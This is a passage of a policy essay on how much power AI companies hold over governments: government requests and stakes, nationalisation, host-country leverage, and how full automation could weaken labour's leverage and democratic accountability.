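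Even a clear legal power to compel AI companies would work better for existing models than for future ones. Officials can check whether a company has delivered a model, but they can't easily tell whether its researchers are doing their best work on the next one.

The government has had more success with requests. While testing unreleased models in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that some of the mathematics behind internet encryption was weaker than experts had thought, and they told the government. The NSA then asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether they all did. Sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused, and that the NSA is considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant findings first (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post).

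Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI replied publicly on 5 December, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause. They also pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating and said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

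The companies may have cooperated because they accepted the NSA's judgement, or because they had the events of June in mind. Either way, the NSA depended on them to report the discoveries, and companies may report less in future if the government punishes them for what they disclose.

### Owning the companies

A small stake in an AI company wouldn't let a government tell its managers what to do, as a controlling stake might. In July 2026 American officials and AI companies discussed government stakes, and OpenAI reportedly offered 5%, worth about $43 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion.

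The US government set a precedent in August 2025 when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in return for grants it had already promised, and agreed not to take a board seat. A similar stake in OpenAI would give the public a share of any profits. It would also give the Treasury a reason to oppose any regulation that lowered the share price, so the company might gain influence over the government.

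Full control would require a takeover, and a president probably can't order one without Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him the authority to do so. Congress can grant that authority, as it did in a 1916 law that President Wilson used the next year to take over the railways. The government ran them until 1920.

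The government would also have to pay for a company it took over, because the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use, normally the property's market value. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, roughly a third of what the federal government collects in a year. A crash would make a takeover much cheaper, and a company that had run out of money might welcome one.

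People who favour nationalisation argue that whoever controls a technology with military uses and large effects on everyone's work should answer to elected officials, and that a single public project could put safety before speed. Opponents reply that nationalisation would remove the competition that produced the technology and give control of it to a few officials, who might use it against their critics. Both sides can cite the Pentagon dispute. Supporters can point out that a private company was deciding which military uses of its model to allow, and opponents can point out that a judge found the government had punished the company for speaking out.

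A government that took over an AI company might not get its staff either. It could seize the weights, the training data and the company's own computers, but American law would not let it force researchers to stay. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Some foreign researchers might also have to leave after a government takeover, because the work could require security clearances they can't easily get.

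If the staff walked out after the purchase, the existing models would still run, and that might be enough for a government that mainly wanted to stop others from using them. But the models would soon fall behind those of any company the government hadn't bought. Nationalising the whole industry would remove the American rivals but not the foreign ones. The case for a takeover gets stronger if AI systems come to do most of the research themselves, since the weights and computers would then be worth more without the staff than they are now.

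### What holds officials back

Officials also hesitate because they use the products. The government told Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months after declaring the company a risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Immediately after the ban, the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic and told it that "we are very close here". By August, the government was discussing using Mythos in sensitive work.

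This operational dependence differs from the dependence on investment in Lindblom's theory because it affected the Pentagon without requiring job losses. Its effect was modest, giving Anthropic time and further talks but not preventing the ban. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that many other vendors had never raised such objections. An army that had built its weapons and planning around one model would find it much harder to switch in six months.

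Competition with China protects AI companies most when the government wants their work to go faster. Officials who fear falling behind will hesitate to close a leading company, bar its foreign researchers, or seize it and risk a walkout. But once officials see the work itself as dangerous, the same competition becomes a reason for secrecy and control. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the cryptography research, and that was one reason to ask for a pause.

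### Governments that only host

Most countries have no frontier AI company of their own. Their governments host these companies' customers, offices and perhaps data centres, but have weaker powers over them than the companies' home governments do.

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a mining company invests, it can choose between countries, so governments compete to offer it low taxes. Once it has dug the mine, it can't move it, so the government can demand better terms. Chile went further that year and nationalised its large American-owned copper mines.

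A data centre follows the same pattern at first. The company can ask several governments for tax breaks and cheap electricity, but after construction it can't move the building or the power lines. The host government can then raise taxes or insist that local users get some of the computing power.

A host government's leverage over an AI data centre doesn't last as long as its leverage over a mine. Chips account for much of the cost of a data centre, and better ones come out every year or two. A company that dislikes its treatment can put the next generation of chips in another country, so the host soon has to compete for investment again. Texas is in much the same position when it bargains with a company that could build in Ohio.

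More importantly, a government that seized a data centre would not get the company's next model, and the company could stop updating any copy left behind. The government would get valuable computers, which it could use to run freely available models. If the company served the country entirely from abroad, there might be nothing to seize except an office.

Host governments can still stop a company from doing business with their citizens. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after adding privacy information and age checks. The European Union can fine the developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. These powers work when the market is worth more to the company than the cost of complying. When it isn't, the company can withhold its products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of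 its models out of the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation.

A host also has to deal with the company's home government. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. The June order still covered foreign nationals everywhere, including British officials, and Britain had no legal means of making Anthropic restore their access. Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all. A host that depends on an American model can therefore lose it because of a dispute between the US government and the company, even if the host and the company both want to keep it running.

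## What happens to the theory if capital no longer needs labour?

Structural power has so far worked through jobs, wages and taxes. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, could stop it from working this way by doing most paid work.

### Jobs and strikes

People who write about this often conflate the claim that voters care about investment because it creates jobs with the claim that workers have power of their own because production stops without them.

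Block and Lindblom need only the claim about jobs. Block's chain would hold even in a country where nobody had ever gone on strike.

In a 1980 essay on collective action, the sociologists Claus Offe and Helmut Wiesenthal argued that workers' power to strike is harder to use than owners' power to withhold investment. An owner can act alone, but one worker staying at home has little effect, so workers have to organise and persuade one another to give up wages for a while. Both kinds of power still come from supplying something the other side needs.

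*The Structure of Class Conflict in Democratic Capitalist Societies* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1982) relies on both claims. It describes a "class compromise" in which workers accept private profit and owners accept democratic institutions that let workers press for more. Workers have a reason to accept profit if firms invest it and wages later rise, and owners have a reason to accept democracy if they would otherwise face endless conflict with workers they can't replace. Full automation would weaken both reasons.

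### If half the workforce stayed at home

Suppose output equals K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is capital and L is labour. Economists often use a formula like this for an economy in which capital and labour need each other. The exponent 0.6 is the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and is roughly the American figure. If half the workers strike, output falls to 0.5^0.6, or 66%, of its previous level.

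Now suppose that machines can do every job and human workers simply add 10% of total output to what the machines produce.

| Workers on strike | Output lost when capital needs labour | Output lost when machines can replace labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 5% |
| 90% | 75% | 9% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) shows how an economy could move from the middle column to the right-hand one. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can eventually do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Some work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, is a bottleneck because the economy can't keep growing unless that work expands too. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, is supplementary.

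The number of computers can grow faster than the number of workers, so machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. A worker's labour is then worth the computing power needed to replace it, and human and machine contributions add together instead of multiplying.

People in this model still have jobs, but wages stop keeping up with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Total wages are at least as high as before, because people could otherwise set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to. That argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, so it could fail if machines competed with people for land or energy.

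The only jobs still done entirely by people are ones the economy does not need in order to grow. A musician might earn a good living, but a musicians' strike would do much less damage than a strike at today's power stations.

Capital could still need labour long after AI can do every job. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. By these estimates, the combined computing power of eight billion people is about 8,000 to 8 million times that of all computers.

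The comparison is crude, because the estimate for computers dates from 2023 and a good algorithm might replace a worker with far less computing power than a brain uses. But the comparison still suggests that workers could keep some leverage for years while companies build enough machines to replace them.

### Why business might lose power

A company that cancels an automated factory puts few people out of work, so voters don't turn against the government over unemployment as they do in Block's account. Some voters might welcome the cancellation if the factory would have competed with them for land and electricity.

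Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that redistribution should become easier "as long as democracy lasts". Governments now limit taxes partly to avoid discouraging hard work and entrepreneurship, a concern that would matter much less if machines did the work. Voters also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages.

But a fall in investment might do more economic damage than it does now. Growth in rich countries currently depends mainly on labour-saving technology, so a lower rate of investment does not permanently slow it. In a fully automated economy, growth would stay lower for as long as people invested less, because machines would build more machines.

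If the government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen a dividend, voters would share in that growth and would notice when a fall in investment cut their payments. Politicians would then have the same reason to keep investors happy as they have today, so redistribution could restore the power of business.

### Why business might gain power

In the 2024 fiscal year, personal income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of American federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 11%. Most personal income tax comes from wages, though some falls on dividends and capital gains. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%.

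Suppose workers receive 60% of national income and pay 30% of it in tax. That tax raises 18% of national income. If the labour share falls to 10%, the same tax raises only 3%. The government could recover the missing 15 points with an extra tax of about 17% on capital income, which now makes up 90% of national income.

The government could still collect tax revenue, but it would come from firms and their owners instead of well over 100 million workers. If a few AI companies earned most of the profits, one of them could cause a budget crisis by moving abroad.

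Capital would also be easier to move. Trammell and Patel point out that firms now have to invest where they can find skilled workers, while an automated factory could go almost anywhere. Faster growth would speed up the move. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, that country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take no more than a year.

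Many large firms could then have an outside option like HSBC's. American AI companies would have a weaker one if Washington kept controlling what they can supply abroad.

#### Could taxes break the dependence?

Korinek and Lockwood would rely first on taxing consumption. A company can't avoid this tax by moving its factory, because the government collects it where people buy things. A constant 25% tax on consumption has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages and on the wealth people already own. But if most people lived on government payments, taxing their spending would mostly take back money the government had just given them. The rest of the revenue would have to come from owners of capital, who might save most of their income or spend it abroad.

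A tax on rents looks more promising. Rents are profits above the minimum needed to make an investment worthwhile, so taxing them doesn't discourage the investment. An AI company with few rivals would probably earn large rents, and the government could tax them heavily. But rents are hard to recognise, because a huge profit might instead be the reward for a risky bet that most companies lost.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes unrelated to human consumption. A consumption tax would miss this activity, so they propose taxing the AI capital itself. They compare deciding how much to tax to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%.

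#### Could public ownership?

A government could also buy shares in AI companies early. The shares would pay most if AI transformed the economy, which is also when revenue from taxes on wages would collapse. Korinek and Lockwood see this as a form of insurance.

A public stake in AI companies would replace the lost revenue, but a government that depended on AI dividends would have even more reason to protect the companies than one with a small stake. Spreading the shares across many companies and countries would weaken that incentive. Norway does this with its oil money, through a fund that owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The strategy would work less well if a handful of AI companies earned most of the world's profits.

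Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, gives some reason to expect governments to adapt. They responded to major economic changes, sometimes belatedly, by creating the welfare state in the late 19th century, modern income tax in the early 20th and value added tax later. But workers had leverage then. Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s partly to draw workers away from the socialists, and he would have had less reason to do so if German industry could have run without workers.

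### A state that needs fewer people

Governments also need people as soldiers and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence keeps states responsive to their citizens, perhaps more than elections do. A state that needs skilled taxpayers has a reason to educate them. A dictator needs soldiers to obey, but they sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives.

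AI could remove these limits without anyone planning a coup. A government might automate its tax office to save money and its army to keep up with a rival, and later find that it could ignore protests it would once have had to answer. Stead and Hobbs add in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that rulers have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn against them. A ruler with loyal AI systems might no longer need these people.

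Drago and Laine (2025) describe a similar loss of incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. The name comes from the "resource curse", the idea that governments rich in oil or minerals neglect their citizens because they don't need their taxes. Drago and Laine predict that powerful people will likewise stop investing in ordinary people once AI produces most of the wealth.

Redistribution might not solve this. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if citizens come to live on state payments, they lose their economic influence over the government, and the government gains economic influence over them.

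AI companies could gain or lose power over governments. A government with an automated army would depend on whoever maintained the army's software, much more than the Pentagon has depended on Claude. But a government that no longer feared its voters would not have to worry about unemployment, and it could seize a company without much concern for the courts. The company would be safest if it could disable the army's systems remotely, but any sensible government would try to remove that ability before it gave those systems control of weapons.

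These arguments rest mostly on history and reasoning about incentives, since no state has yet automated its army or civil service. Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions as an unlikely but very damaging outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption.

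That assumption matters because people would become more valuable if progress stopped while they still did some of the essential work. Trammell and Patel accept that the labour share could even rise in that case.

### Power that doesn't come from work

Retired people are the best evidence that voters can have political influence without economic leverage. They can't strike and they pay little tax on wages, yet American politicians are reluctant to cut Social Security, which takes more than a fifth of federal spending. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in a state that still depends on workers, many of whom expect to retire or have retired parents. Nobody has seen what happens to pensions in a state that doesn't depend on workers.

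Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive with some deliberate effort. They compare the problem to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work and now requires a trip to the gym. They also suggest that people could have power through their ability to destroy things, even if nobody needed their labour. This suggestion is the weakest part of their case, because a government could use the threat of sabotage to justify the surveillance that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Votes, courts and widely held shares seem a better basis for democracy, but they work only while the people with weapons respect them.

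Oil states are the usual historical comparison, but they are an imperfect guide. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make governments more authoritarian. Michael Ross, another political scientist, has argued that oil did hinder democracy after about 1980, once governments had taken control of it from foreign companies.

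In the 1970s, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Venezuela relied largely on oil revenue, and all three took over the companies that pumped the oil. Those takeovers count against the idea that companies gain power when a government depends on them for revenue. AI companies are more mobile and would be harder to take over. But citizens may be in more danger than the oil states suggest, because even the richest of those states still need human soldiers and officials.

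### How far automation has gone

The labour share is still far from the one in Restrepo's model. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that it has been around 60% of GDP in the United States for more than a century. An official measure for nonfarm businesses fell from about 63% in 2000 to 57% in 2016, but that was before generative AI. In Furman's simulation, the data centre boom slightly lowered unemployment.

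Long (2026) argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* that fears for the tax base are probably overstated and that governments should not redesign their taxes in anticipation. This advice is reasonable for taxes that a government can change quickly, but weaker for public shareholdings, because a government that waited until wages had fallen would have to buy the shares after their price had risen.

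Forecasts of full automation vary widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so much of that 69-year gap must come from the wording. The survey predates most of the progress in AI agents. Trammell and Patel write that full automation is likely to come soon if forecasters and AI developers are right.

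### The staff of AI companies

Automation won't reach everyone at once. Restrepo expects that if its pace depends on new algorithms, workers whose tasks machines can't yet do will earn large temporary premiums while others suddenly lose income. AI researchers are now in the first group. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, attributes their bargaining power to their scarce skills and how easily they can change jobs.

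Tech workers have used their leverage to oppose their employers' government work. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The employees changed Google's policy but did not stop the programme, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors.

Google and Amazon workers later campaigned unsuccessfully against a contract with Israel, and Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins in 2024. Reis sees signs that staff now resist military work less than before.

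In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A petition is much weaker than a strike. But if many of the signatories refused to work on the next model, their employers would struggle to replace them, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023 when most of its staff threatened to leave.

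An AI company's power is less secure than its size suggests, because its managers can defy a government only if its researchers stay, and some of them may agree with the government. AI companies are trying to automate AI research, which would free managers from depending on them. Staff who want to slow the work down therefore have more leverage now than they will have if that automation succeeds.
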